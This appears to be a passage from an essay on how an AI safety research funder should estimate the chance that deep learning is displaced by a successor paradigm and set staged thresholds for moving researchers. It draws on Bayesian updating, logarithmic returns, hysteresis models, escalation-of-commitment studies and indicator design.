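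AI has some identifiable timescales too. Human text may run out around 2028, spending on data centres can't keep multiplying, and AI systems are taking over a growing share of AI research. Alexander thinks the growth in researchers, human and artificial, will bring a successor sooner than Lindy's law predicts, so he treats the law as an upper bound on the wait. A skeptic could answer that the same growth helps deep learning improve, which would delay any replacement. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini describes an analogy he used to believe, that a tower can keep getting taller and never reach the moon, and deep learning might fail as expert systems did. He objects that physical laws limit the tower. Nobody has found a comparable law for neural networks, so if such a limit exists, we don't know when deep learning will reach it.

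Age is still relevant. *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Kierland and Monton, 2005) criticises details of Gott's argument but defends its central insight that, in many circumstances, the longer a process has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Caves himself accepts the rule where no timescale can be found.

When there are other cases to learn from, survival analysis is a better method. The economist John Q (2007) points out in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* that researchers have long used it to estimate such durations, for example how long people stay unemployed. It counts both finished spells and the time so far in unfinished ones. Very roughly, expert systems led their field for 10 years, Gaussian mixtures for 25, and hand-designed image features and phrase-based translation for 10 each. Deep learning has led for 14 years so far. Together, that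 makes four endings in 69 years, or 5.8 percent a year. If the rate is constant, the chance of an ending within five years is 1 − e^(−0.29), or 25 percent.

The close match with Lindy's 24 percent is partly luck. The four methods are on the list because they were displaced, which pushes the estimate up, and three of them led in only one application. A funder who thinks deep learning's breadth and investment make it much harder to displace could defend a prior of 5 percent, or about 1 percent a year. The evidence can't show whether 5 or 24 percent is the better prior, so it is best to run the calculation with both.

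### Combining the signals

Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen:

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Each LR is a signal's likelihood ratio, and multiplying them is valid only if the signals are independent once we know whether a replacement is under way. The event is something replacing deep learning within five years. The values below are illustrative, and only the first is based on a count, which is crude.

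| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Measured slowdown in scaling | 2 | Plateaus are common in technologies that survive |
| Human text runs out | 1.2 | This would happen at about the same time anyway |
| A non-neural or hybrid system matches the best models in three unrelated domains | 8 | Assumes a 40% chance of seeing this if a replacement is coming and 5% if not |
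| Investment shifts to alternatives | 1.5 | Money follows fashion and has tended to arrive late |

A prior of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. The four ratios multiply to 28.8, which raises the odds to 1.52 and the probability to 60 percent.

That figure probably counts some evidence twice. If developers ran short of text, scaling would slow, and investors would respond by putting more money into alternatives. All three signals would then have one cause, and the second and third would add little to the first. The ratio for investment should therefore compare only cases where scaling has already slowed. Among those, the shift in investment may be hardly more probable if deep learning is being replaced than if it is not, so the ratio could be close to 1. If the three signals together get a single ratio of 2, the total is 2 × 8 = 16 and the probability is 46 percent.

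| Evidence | From a prior of 5% | From the Lindy prior of 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, data and investment, with one shared cause | 10% | 38% |
| The same three, independent | 16% | 53% |
| Hybrid result alone | 30% | 71% |
| All four, with the first three sharing a cause | 46% | 83% |
| All four, independent | 60% | 90% |

The choice of prior affects the estimate more than whether the signals are treated as independent. With all four signals present, assuming a shared cause lowers the estimate by 14 points under the lower prior and by 7 under the higher one, while switching priors changes it by 30 points or more. Two funders who agree on all the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether deep learning will probably last, so they should compare priors before arguing about the latest benchmark.

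The hybrid result matters more than the other three signals combined. Starting from the lower prior, it alone raises the probability to 30 percent, while the other three raise it only to 16 percent even if they are independent. The estimate depends heavily on the hybrid result's ratio of 8, which nobody has measured, so a funder should test other values. If the true ratio were 4, all four signals with a shared cause would give 30 percent from the lower prior instead of 46. Money spent on checking a hybrid claim properly is likely to improve the estimate more than another forecast of when text will run out.

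In November 2024, double counting could have badly distorted a reader's estimate. Olson's column reported disappointing results at OpenAI and Google, a delay at Anthropic and Sutskever's remark. A reader who treated these as four independent signals with a ratio of 2 each would have multiplied the odds by 16 and gone from 5 to 46 percent, the same as for a slowdown plus a confirmed hybrid result. But weaker returns from pre-training could explain all four reports, and a reader who counted them as one signal would have gone from 5 to about 10 percent.

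The absence of a signal is also evidence. Suppose a slowdown would be visible in 60 percent of cases where a replacement is coming and 30 percent where it isn't, which matches the ratio of 2. Seeing no slowdown then has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. By the same reasoning, the absence of a broad hybrid result has a ratio of 0.6/0.95, or 0.63. Neither signal was present in autumn 2026. If the two signals are independent, applying both ratios lowers the Lindy prior from 24 to 10 percent. The 5 percent prior would fall to about 2 percent, but it should stay at 5 if the person who chose it had already accounted for the steady progress.

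These reductions should reassure a funder only a little. In speech, images and translation, outsiders had at most three years' warning, so there might be no public sign in 2026 of a successor to deep learning that will take over in 2030.

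## Deciding how much research to move, and how early

How many researchers a funder should move depends on the probability of a successor to deep learning, how quickly extra researchers become less useful, and how much warning a successor would give. When neither a slowdown nor a broad hybrid result has appeared, the Lindy prior gives about a 10 percent chance that something replaces deep learning within five years. That is too low to justify moving everyone, but moving nobody would mean having no preparation if a successor arrived.

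### From a probability to a share

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts in *The law of logarithmic returns* that in areas made up of many dissimilar problems, such as research or lobbying, returns grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. Going from 10 people to 20 would then achieve as much as going from 100 to 200. He supports this with data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and past research progress.

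A rule for dividing a budget follows directly. Let pᵢ be the probability of scenario i and xᵢ the share of the budget that prepares for it. The value weight vᵢ is how much a given percentage increase in that preparation, done now, would be worth if the scenario came about. The funder wants to maximise

Σ pᵢvᵢ ln xᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1.

At the best allocation, moving one more person from one scenario to another gains nothing, so the marginal value pᵢvᵢ/xᵢ must be the same for every scenario. Each share is therefore proportional to pᵢvᵢ:

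xᵢ = pᵢvᵢ / Σ pⱼvⱼ

Suppose either deep learning lasts or a successor replaces it. Work on deep learning has a weight of 1, and work on the successor has a weight of v. If the probability of replacement is 10 percent, the successor's share of the research is 0.1v/(0.9 + 0.1v). When v is 1, that is 10 people out of 100.

| Value weight v | Share at 5% | Share at 10% | Share at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
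| 0.25 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5 | 21% | 36% | 61% |

The weight matters as much as the probability, and it is at least as uncertain. Moderate errors do little harm, however. If the right share is 10 percent, choosing 5 percent loses as much value as a 2 percent budget cut, choosing 20 percent as much as a 4 percent cut, and choosing 1 percent as much as a 13 percent cut. The difference between 7 and 12 percent is therefore hardly worth arguing over, but having almost nobody on the problem is a serious mistake.

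*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* objects to assuming smooth returns of this kind, because advanced AI may either go well or kill everyone. If safety takes a fixed amount of research, an extra person matters only when the total would otherwise fall just short. But nobody knows the required amount, and Cotton-Barratt argued earlier that even a single problem has roughly logarithmic expected returns when its difficulty is unknown. If the required amount is between 10 and 10,000 person-years, and is equally likely to fall within each doubling, every doubling of effort in that range adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

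The logarithm is inaccurate for very small efforts. Half a person working on each of five successors would probably achieve nothing, so a small hedge should support one or two teams large enough to make progress.

### What raises or lowers the weight

Transfer lowers the share of research that should be dedicated to the successor, because work on deep learning then covers part of the successor's safety research. In the extreme case, work that transfers is a perfect substitute for dedicated work. In that case, if the formula gives a share s and a fraction T of current work transfers, the dedicated share falls to (s − T)/(1 − T), or to zero once T reaches s. With s at 10 percent, there would be no reason for a separate team if at least 10 percent of current work transferred.

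That is too optimistic, because a successor would also bring problems that current work doesn't address. Byrnes, for example, studies which reward functions would give a brain-like learner something resembling human social instincts, a question that better LLM monitoring won't answer. A better estimate would multiply v by the fraction of the successor's safety problems that current research doesn't address. If that fraction is a half and nothing else changes v, the 10 percent share becomes 5 percent.

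The weight also depends on whether anyone can do useful work before the new systems exist. Byrnes can study brains, but a team preparing for an unknown algorithm, with nothing similar in nature or in use, has much less to go on and may spend years on the wrong one. The 10 percent probability also covers several possible successors. If it is divided evenly among four, each one justifies assigning 2.5 people in 100, which is a reason to prefer work that would help with more than one, such as control procedures or theory.

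Christiano's 2016 argument for working on prosaic AGI alignment is still the best case for concentrating on the known paradigm even if it may not last. Besides bounding the value of knowing the details in advance, he noted that existing alignment proposals barely depended on the details researchers would learn while building such an AI. Finding an approach that worked for even one setting of those details would be a big accomplishment, and researchers could check afterwards how sensitive it was to them. He considered work on a concrete model one of the best ways to make progress, even for people certain that at least one qualitative change was coming. Failure would also be informative, because strong evidence that nobody can align prosaic AGI would mean that developers couldn't catch up on safety later and would have to coordinate to avoid building it.

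Christiano's rough numbers fit the formula. He gives tenfold weight to powerful AI that arrives within 15 years. If all of that weight went to the prosaic scenario, a 10 percent probability would justify a share of 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53 percent. This overstates his case a little, since other kinds of AI could also arrive early, but it shows how he could make prosaic AGI the field's largest focus without thinking it likely. Deep learning is now the leading candidate for powerful AI, so his argument for focusing on it is stronger.

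The factor of ten is open to question. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, separates the probability of a scenario from the leverage of work on it, and warns that the usual argument for favouring short timelines leaves out major considerations that favour long ones. For instance, a programme that starts now has more time to train people and build on its own results if the successor is 15 years away.

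The opposing argument is that research outside deep learning is neglected. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Greenblatt objects that he doesn't feel strongly that LLMs will reach superintelligence, and that his views don't depend on it. For judging neglect, what people work on matters more than what they expect. In the example portfolio, theory that doesn't depend on neural networks has 5 percent of the staff, or under 3 percent if the total includes iterative alignment.

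For the field as a whole, the logarithm already accounts for neglect, so raising v to reflect neglect would count it twice. A single funder has to consider what everyone else is doing. Suppose 970 people work on deep learning and 30 on successors. At a 10 percent probability and a weight of 1, the next person is worth 0.1/30 on successors, which is 3.6 times the 0.9/970 they would be worth on deep learning. A funder with 50 new people should then put all of them on successors, and successors would still have less than 10 percent of the field's people.

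The advantage disappears if v is below about 0.28. Someone who thinks present research mostly transfers, and that little else can be done in advance, could reasonably choose a lower value. I doubt anyone knows v to within a factor of two.

### How much warning a successor would give

Waiting for a signal works only if the research takes less time than the lead time between the signal and the systems that matter. Byrnes thinks the lead time will be far too short. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research and development between a successor's first impressive results and superintelligence. A team of 100 would complete 30 person-years of work in under four months. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that LLMs keep improving, puts millions of person-years in the same gap.

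Byrnes argues that imitating human text makes LLMs useful long before they can go beyond what people know, whereas a brain-like system would start from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Any obstacle that could keep such a system from superintelligence, he argues, would also have kept it from doing intellectual work that LLMs can't do, so most of the difficulties would already be solved by the time it impressed anyone. He also guesses that training it would take about a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, which would put it within reach of tens of thousands of groups. He allows at most two years between the two milestones, and possibly no time at all if a single training run passes both.

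Greenblatt replies that weaker versions would come first. Developers would run them on huge clusters before anyone found the efficient version, and would combine them with LLMs, which would blend the new method into existing trends. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

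Greenblatt estimates from AlphaGo Zero's training curves that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, that would give 2.1 to 3.5 years of warning, but only if the first impressive version already fills the largest available cluster. If it used only a hundredth of one, its developers could rent a hundred times more almost at once. A successor to deep learning that first impresses people using a few chips would therefore need a more urgent response than one that needs a data centre.

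Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help, for the reason he gives about people who hear a friend say something odd. He compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies LLMs will automate much human work first. The new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake people, which is quite unlike a sudden breakthrough by a small group.

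A reader of their exchange added that evolution improves brains in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must be made of parts that are each useful on their own. Another reader replied that engineers copying a steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that runs until they add the last piece. Nobody can settle this disagreement without knowing the algorithm.

### What each view implies for a standing hedge

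A standing hedge is a share of the portfolio that stays on successors or paradigm-independent work regardless of the indicators. Its size depends on how much of the work must be done before the warning. This estimate assumes the necessary research takes five years. That is a guess, but not an excessive one, since Byrnes has worked on the safety of brain-like AI since 2021 and was still relating his findings about social instincts to reinforcement learning in early 2026. With L years of warning, a fraction 1 − L/5 of the work must be done beforehand. The last column uses that fraction as v, at a probability of 10 percent.

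| View | Warning | Work needed beforehand | Standing hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 30 person-years and a team of 100 | 0.3 years | 94% | 9% |
| Greenblatt, fast case | 0.5 years | 90% | 9% |
| Byrnes, longest case | 2 years | 60% | 6% |
| Greenblatt, "a few years" taken as three | 3 years | 40% | 4% |
| Greenblatt, slow case | About 10 years | None | None |

Greenblatt's range covers the whole transition to superintelligence and varies with what one counts, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, most of them give a hedge of 4 to 9 percent, and getting the share wrong by a factor of two does little harm. The dispute matters more for whether a funder can expand the hedge later. If Greenblatt is right, the funder can keep it small and expand it when weak versions appear, but if Byrnes is right, there will be no preparation beyond the initial hedge.

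Byrnes would reject the 10 percent figure. He thinks LLMs will never reach superintelligence and that the next paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. A funder who agrees should use the probability that the first superintelligent AI is something other than deep learning, instead of a five-year probability, and would then put most of the portfolio into research on successors.

A hedge also shortens the time needed to expand later. If a research group can at most double each year, growing to 35 people takes at least 2.8 years from a start of five, but 5.1 years from a start of one. Outsiders had at most three years' warning of the past displacements, so a group of five would barely have time to reach 35, and one person would not.

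### What moving costs

Researchers who change subject have to learn new methods and a new literature, so they will probably do less useful work at first. Suppose a large change of subject cuts a team's useful output by two thirds for 18 months. This loss, or pivot penalty, would equal a year of the team's work. If a smaller change halved output for a year, the loss would be six months.

A funder should therefore prefer small changes to researchers' work where those are enough. An interpretability researcher who tries familiar tools on a network trained without gradients changes much less than one who takes up neuroscience. For neuroscience work, it may be better to hire a neuroscientist.

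Moving can also break up teams and end their access to unreleased models. People who work well together may not stay together when their subject changes, and the skills that helped Olah's team switch to transformers were hard to describe and would be even harder to replace. Access depends on trust between a laboratory and particular outsiders. METR spent months inside Anthropic, and a group that gave up such an arrangement couldn't count on getting it back.

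### Why there should be two thresholds

If moving people took no time or money, a funder could move them whenever the estimated probability rose above a break-even value and return them whenever it fell below. In practice each move takes both, and a funder following this rule would keep moving the same team back and forth if the estimate fluctuated around that value.

Economists have studied the same problem in firms that enter and leave a market. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considers a firm whose selling price follows a random walk. Entering or leaving gives up the chance to wait and learn more. The firm should therefore enter only at a price above its running cost plus the interest on the cost of entry, and leave only at a price below its running cost minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between the two prices it stays idle or active, as it was before,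 which economists call hysteresis. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, uses this to explain why real firms are slow to invest and then stay in business through long periods of losses.

For a research funder, the probability of a successor takes the place of the price. Consider a team whose work on a successor would be exactly as valuable as its present work at a probability of 20 percent, and proportionally more or less valuable at other probabilities. The funder discounts future benefits at r = 25 percent a year, because staff leave and fields change. The estimated probability drifts by about 5 percentage points a year, which is a quarter of the break-even value, so σ = 0.25. If each move costs k years of the team's work, a symmetric version of the model puts both thresholds a fraction h away from break-even, where

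h − tanh(βh)/β = rk, with β = √(2r)/σ

| Cost of each move | Move out above | Move back below | The same, ignoring the value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 32% | 8% | 25% and 15% |
| 6 months | 28% | 12% | 22.5% and 17.5% |
| 5 weeks | 24% | 16% | 20.5% and 19.5% |

Cutting the cost by 90% narrows the gap only from 24 points to 8, consistent with Dixit's finding that hysteresis is significant even when sunk costs are small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows for a broader class of models that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise. It also finds that more persistent shocks make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave. A funder should likewise respond sooner to lasting evidence, such as a reproduced hybrid result, than to a slowdown that may end when a pause in training ends.

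The thresholds are based on the assumption that a funder who waits can still move research later. If Byrnes is right, moving it may no longer help by the time the evidence arrives. The two thresholds therefore suit large moves of existing staff, but the standing hedge should start before either is met.

### A staged schedule

For a portfolio of 100 people, the calculations above suggest starting small and then moving teams one at a time. Each team has a higher break-even value than the last, because the successor's safety work is less neglected by the time that team moves. The thresholds below assume that each move loses a year of work and that the break-even values for the three teams are 10, 20 and 30 percent.

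| Stage | People on successors | Start when the probability is | Reverse when it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting grant | 1 or 2, for up to a year | Any | The grant ends by itself |
| Standing team | 5 | Any | Never on the indicators alone |
| Major shift, first team | 15 | Above 18% | Below 2% |
| Major shift, second team | 25 | Above 32% | Below 8% |
| Major shift, third team | 35 | Above 44% | Below 16% |

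The scouting grant should pay for finding out which successors a team could usefully study now and trying existing safety methods on small networks trained without gradients. If grantees find nothing tractable for a particular successor, the standing team can work on control and theory instead. The 2 percent figure is the least reliable in the table because an estimate that close to zero can't keep drifting by 5 points a year. In practice, the first team would probably stay where it was.

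For a funder who starts from the 5 percent prior, a confirmed hybrid result alone raises the probability to 30 percent, enough to move the first team but not the second. If all four signals appear and three of them share a cause, the probability rises to 46 percent, enough to move all three teams. A funder who starts from the unadjusted Lindy prior of 24 percent would move the first team before seeing any signal.

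## Writing the decision rule in advance and keeping to it

A schedule of staged moves is useful only if the funder follows it when the evidence arrives. By then the people deciding may have spent years building a deep learning programme, and they will find it easy to wait another quarter. The usual remedy is to write down in advance which evidence will lead to which action. The case for this is decent but weaker than its popularity suggests, and it depends partly on who writes the rule.

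### Evidence for deciding early

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive who splits research money between a company's divisions. Some students chose which division to back, while others inherited the choice. They then learned how the division had performed and decided how much more to give it. When the division was failing, students who had chosen it tended to give it more than those who had inherited the choice. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

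Later attempts to repeat the result have been less successful. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports no sign of the effect among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that every programme head will persist with a failing programme.

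Experiments with senior executives are closer to a funder's situation. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* found that executives deciding whether to stop selling a failing new product were strongly biased towards carrying on. The researchers then tested five remedies. Better information hardly helped, because the executives interpreted it in the product's favour. Having them write their own stopping rules at launch hardly helped either. The two best remedies were committing the executives to a rule set for them in advance and having somebody new decide whether to stop.

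Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that the three most effective remedies were setting minimum targets beforehand, making failure less threatening, and judging people on how they decided instead of on how things turned out. The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on rules that people set for themselves, but a funder can avoid that problem by having someone outside the programme choose the values. Outside the laboratory, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for having a project reviewed by someone other than the person who started it.

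ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, builds some of this into its structure. Its program directors serve renewable three-year terms, so projects often get a new reviewer, and the law requires directors to recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold ‘em* that staff changed projects often, especially the timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or money was cut produced fewer short-term results than uncut projects of similar final size.

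Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of active management, combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start, can make public research funding more productive. But ARPA-E's staff use their discretion, so the study gives more support to regular reviews by people who can end a project than to automatic rules. It also can't show whether projects that were cut produced less because of the cuts or because staff had correctly picked the weaker ones. Since staff responded unevenly to good and bad news, a funder of safety research has reason to write rules for expanding a team as well as for shrinking one.

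Research on prediction also supports using rules. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a crude formula that adds up the relevant factors with equal weights often predicts better than an expert, partly because it always gives the same prediction from the same evidence. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average, although around half of the comparisons were nearly tied.

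These formulas predict events that happen thousands of times, so researchers can check them. AI has had only a handful of paradigm changes, too few to fit reliable weights. Dawes's result still suggests that applying rough likelihood ratios consistently may be better than judging each new headline afresh.

### What a rule can't foresee

Meehl himself raised the standard objection. If a formula predicts, with good reason, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

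In AI, there may be many unforeseen facts that justify overriding a decision rule. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns against using indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated tests built to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. According to RAND, this is because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Yet the report recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

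These two pieces of advice are compatible if the response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A trigger can automatically start an inquiry or a small grant, but a decision to move a team should only be the default, and the funder can overrule it in writing. Overrides need a limit because, as Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust observed in 1989, clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions. A funder can let an override expire after 90 days unless someone other than its author renews it, and can keep a list of past overrides to see whether they helped.

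### Choosing indicators that could change the decision

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a way to choose indicators, called canaries. Researchers ask experts in several fields what present methods can't do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a causal map, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. The canaries are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only route to something important.

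The questions should stay within each expert's knowledge. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day more reliably than they can list the steps to human-level AI. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, describes an earlier trial that used interviews with 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or AI and the rest in fields such as psychology, neuroscience and philosophy. One question was what deep learning would never be able to do. Cremer and Whittlestone identified three candidate canaries: representing the parts of a scene separately so that a system can recombine them, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as intentions. They drew the map themselves, without the expert group their method calls for, and describe the results as preliminary.

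The experts' list also shows why a canary for AI progress can be misleading about a change of paradigm. It included grammar, reading comprehension and answering open questions about images, all of which LLMs now do well. Each success was a sign of AI progress, but also evidence that deep learning didn't need replacing. A funder should therefore record which kind of system passes each milestone first. Continual learning, which is also on the list, would be far more relevant if it came from a system trained without gradient descent than if it came from an LLM.

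Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor a few false canaries (early warning signs) than miss a real one. They also admit that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner, and that the last steps might follow a canary too quickly for anyone to prepare.

The Forecasting Research Institute starts instead by asking which events, by which date, would most change an expert's mind. It calls the resulting network of questions a conditional tree. In a 2024 trial on the risk of human extinction from AI, the institute drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI specialists and three very accurate generalist forecasters. In ratings by eight forecasters, the average question due to resolve by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. With so few raters, the factor of nine is very uncertain.

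There are several ways to measure how informative a question is. A simple one is the average change it would cause in the forecast:

P(yes)·|p_yes − p| + P(no)·|p_no − p|

Here p is the present estimate, and p_yes and p_no are what it would become after each answer. This example uses the 5 percent prior and the earlier probabilities for a slowdown (60 percent if a replacement is coming, 30 percent if not) and for a broad hybrid result (40 percent and 5 percent). The average change is just under 3 percentage points for the slowdown and just over 3 for the hybrid result, so the two indicators look almost equally informative.

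But they affect the decision very differently. The next table updates each prior for the presence or absence of each signal and compares the results with the thresholds for moving the first, second and third teams (18, 32 and 44 percent).

| Signals confirmed | Estimate from the Lindy prior of 24% | Teams to move | Estimate from a 5% prior | Teams to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
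| Slowdown only | 29% | 1 | 6% | 0 |
| Broad hybrid result only | 59% | 3 | 19% | 1 |
| Both | 83% | 3 | 46% | 3 |

For a funder who starts at 5 percent, a hybrid result alone would be just enough to move a team, but a slowdown alone would change nothing. That funder should spend most of the monitoring budget on checking hybrid claims. A funder who starts from the Lindy prior has reason to pay for monitoring both.

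### Turning an indicator into a trigger

A usable trigger names the source of the measurement, the threshold, the date someone will check it, the action that follows, the person responsible and the date the trigger expires. The expiry date forces the funder to reconsider the threshold before it becomes out of date. "We will reconsider if scaling stalls" is not yet a rule, because people can argue indefinitely about whether scaling has stalled.

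A public bet on transformers shows how much the wording matters. Jonathan Frankle, a machine learning researcher, bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks. Sasha Rush, who co-wrote the work on repeated training data, took the other side. In November 2026 Frankle looked likely to win, since no model without attention was known to lead the main language benchmarks. But several leading developers don't disclose their full architectures, and some published models, such as AI21's Jamba, mix attention with state-space layers. A funder who used this wording would need to say in advance who decides whether such a mixture is transformer-like and which benchmarks count.

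The bet also has little bearing on most safety budgets, even though its deadline is clear. If Rush won because of a recurrent LLM that still reasoned in text, no line of research in the example portfolio would lose most of its value.

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army in the early 1990s, focuses on what the plan needs. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would ruin the plan, then pick those that could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each one, they choose a signpost, an event that shows the assumption is becoming less safe. They also choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, and shaping actions, which try to prevent it. The six technical conditions in the audit of safety research are assumptions of this kind. Here are three of them with possible entries.

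| Assumption | Signpost | Hedging action | Shaping action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends before release | A leading developer sells a model whose weights change during use | Test whether safety scores still hold after a month of use | Ask developers to save regular copies of the weights |
| The system reasons in readable text | A leading developer releases an agent that plans in hidden states | Pay for monitors that read actions or activations | Ask developers to keep reasoning readable |
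| Developers train by gradient descent | A system trained another way matches the best models in three domains | Try existing safety tools on small networks trained without gradients | Probably none |

The first two signposts could appear while deep learning remains dominant. If the reports about Safe Superintelligence's project are right, the first could appear fairly soon.

Climate adaptation planners have developed tests for a good signpost. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, helped develop adaptive pathways, in which a government plans a sequence of measures and switches from one to the next as conditions change. In 2018, she and her colleagues proposed judging a signpost by whether it can be measured, arrives in time, is reliable, will convince the people who must act, and fits into an institution's existing decisions.

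Arriving in time is the hardest test here. If a group can at most double each year, growing from five people to 15 takes 1.6 years. Add the time needed to confirm each signal:

| Signal | Time to confirm | Time until 15 people are in place |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, lower threshold of 4 points | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Slowdown, higher threshold of 8 points | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Broad hybrid result, reproduced by a second team | 0.5 years (assumed) | 2.1 years |

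In speech, images and translation, a promising result from the new method gave outsiders one to three years' warning. The hybrid signal would therefore have been roughly in time for speech and translation but too late for images. The higher slowdown threshold would have been too late for all three, unless progress had slowed well before the new method appeared. This is another reason to have the standing team in place beforehand.

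### A rule sheet for $50 million a year

Suppose a funder accepts the Lindy prior and spends $50 million a year, which pays for about 100 people at $500,000 each, including computing. It spends $2.5 million on a standing team of five, $1 million on scouting grants and small experiments, and $0.5 million on checking claims. The remaining $46 million goes to safety research on deep learning.

Three outside panelists who take no money from the funder set the values and confirm the results. The sheet takes effect on 1 January 2027, and every line expires on 31 December 2027 unless the board renews it. Renewal carries over the running total S of shortfalls in the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a slowdown can take more than a year to show.

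| Signal | Source and dates | Value | Action | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling slows | Latest edition of Epoch's index, within a month of each quarter's end | S reaches 4 | Two-month inquiry into chips, pauses and testing errors | Analyst |
| Scaling slows | The same, plus the inquiry | S reaches 8 with no other cause found | Count a slowdown in the estimate | Panel |
| Data runs short | A yearly repeat of Kim and colleagues' experiment on ten times as much text, due in June | The gain from tuning and averaging falls below 1.5 times | Ask developers for results on the other substitutes | Analyst |
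| Data runs short | Published results, checked quarterly | A new learner needs a tenth of the data across a 100-fold range | Begin the six checks within a month | Analyst |
| Rival appears | The six checks, within three months of a credible claim | Grade 3, with most of the work done outside gradient-trained networks | Spend up to $300,000 on a second test | Analyst |
| Rival appears | The second team's report, within six months | The result holds | Count a broad hybrid result in the estimate | Panel |
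| Investment shifts | List of funding rounds and letters to laboratories, January and July | Money for methods outside deep learning reaches 0.5% of the four firms' capital spending over two years, or 10% of a laboratory's research computation | Ask for access to the method and begin the six checks | Analyst |
| Anything else | Written request at any time | Two of five named advisers agree | Meet within two weeks, with up to $200,000 to spend | Director |

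When the panel counts a signal, the funder reads the new estimate from the table of priors and signals. Each time the estimate crosses a threshold, ten people, or $5 million a year, move to work on successors. The director must start the first move within three months or publish the reasons for not doing so. More teams follow as the group can take them on, and the lower set of thresholds determines when they move back.

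Only the slowdown and the hybrid result change the estimate. The data and investment lines lead only to further checks, to avoid counting one cause twice. The values of 1.5 times and 0.5 percent and the list of sums are judgements. A funder who disagrees can change them without changing the design.

The last line covers "broken leg" cases, in which someone learns an important fact that the rule's indicators miss. For example, if an LLM discovered a new learning algorithm inside a laboratory, there might be no funding round, benchmark result or slowdown, but an adviser might still hear about it.

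### Running the sheet on the evidence of late 2026

If this sheet had been in force in mid-November 2026, no trigger for moving a team would have fired. The running total S was zero at the end of September, and two newer models had since taken the lead on Epoch's index. Even with no further records, S could not reach 4 before the end of March 2027, or 8 before the end of June.

The first data line has no result yet, because Kim and colleagues ran smaller tests than the sheet requires. The analyst should record the result as missing, not as "no signal", and commission the experiment. No system has been shown to meet the second data line, since there is no evidence that Mao's hybrid keeps its advantage across a 100-fold range.

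No rival had reached grade 3, though AXIOM and Seed IQ were each due another test. Investment outside deep learning was close to zero. It would have needed to total about $3.7 billion to reach 0.5 percent of the four firms' spending in 2026 alone. The laboratories' use of computation was unknown, so the analyst would send the letters in January.

The estimate therefore stays at 10 percent, below the 18 percent needed for the first team. The funder keeps the standing team, pays for the data experiment and the two retests, and otherwise leaves its researchers where they are.

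Testing the sheet on past events is also useful. In November 2024, its users would have correctly ignored newspaper reports that scaling had hit a wall, because newspapers are not among its sources. In the 2012 case, it would have signalled a change two years too late for anyone working only on image recognisers. Such researchers should require a lead in one domain instead of three.

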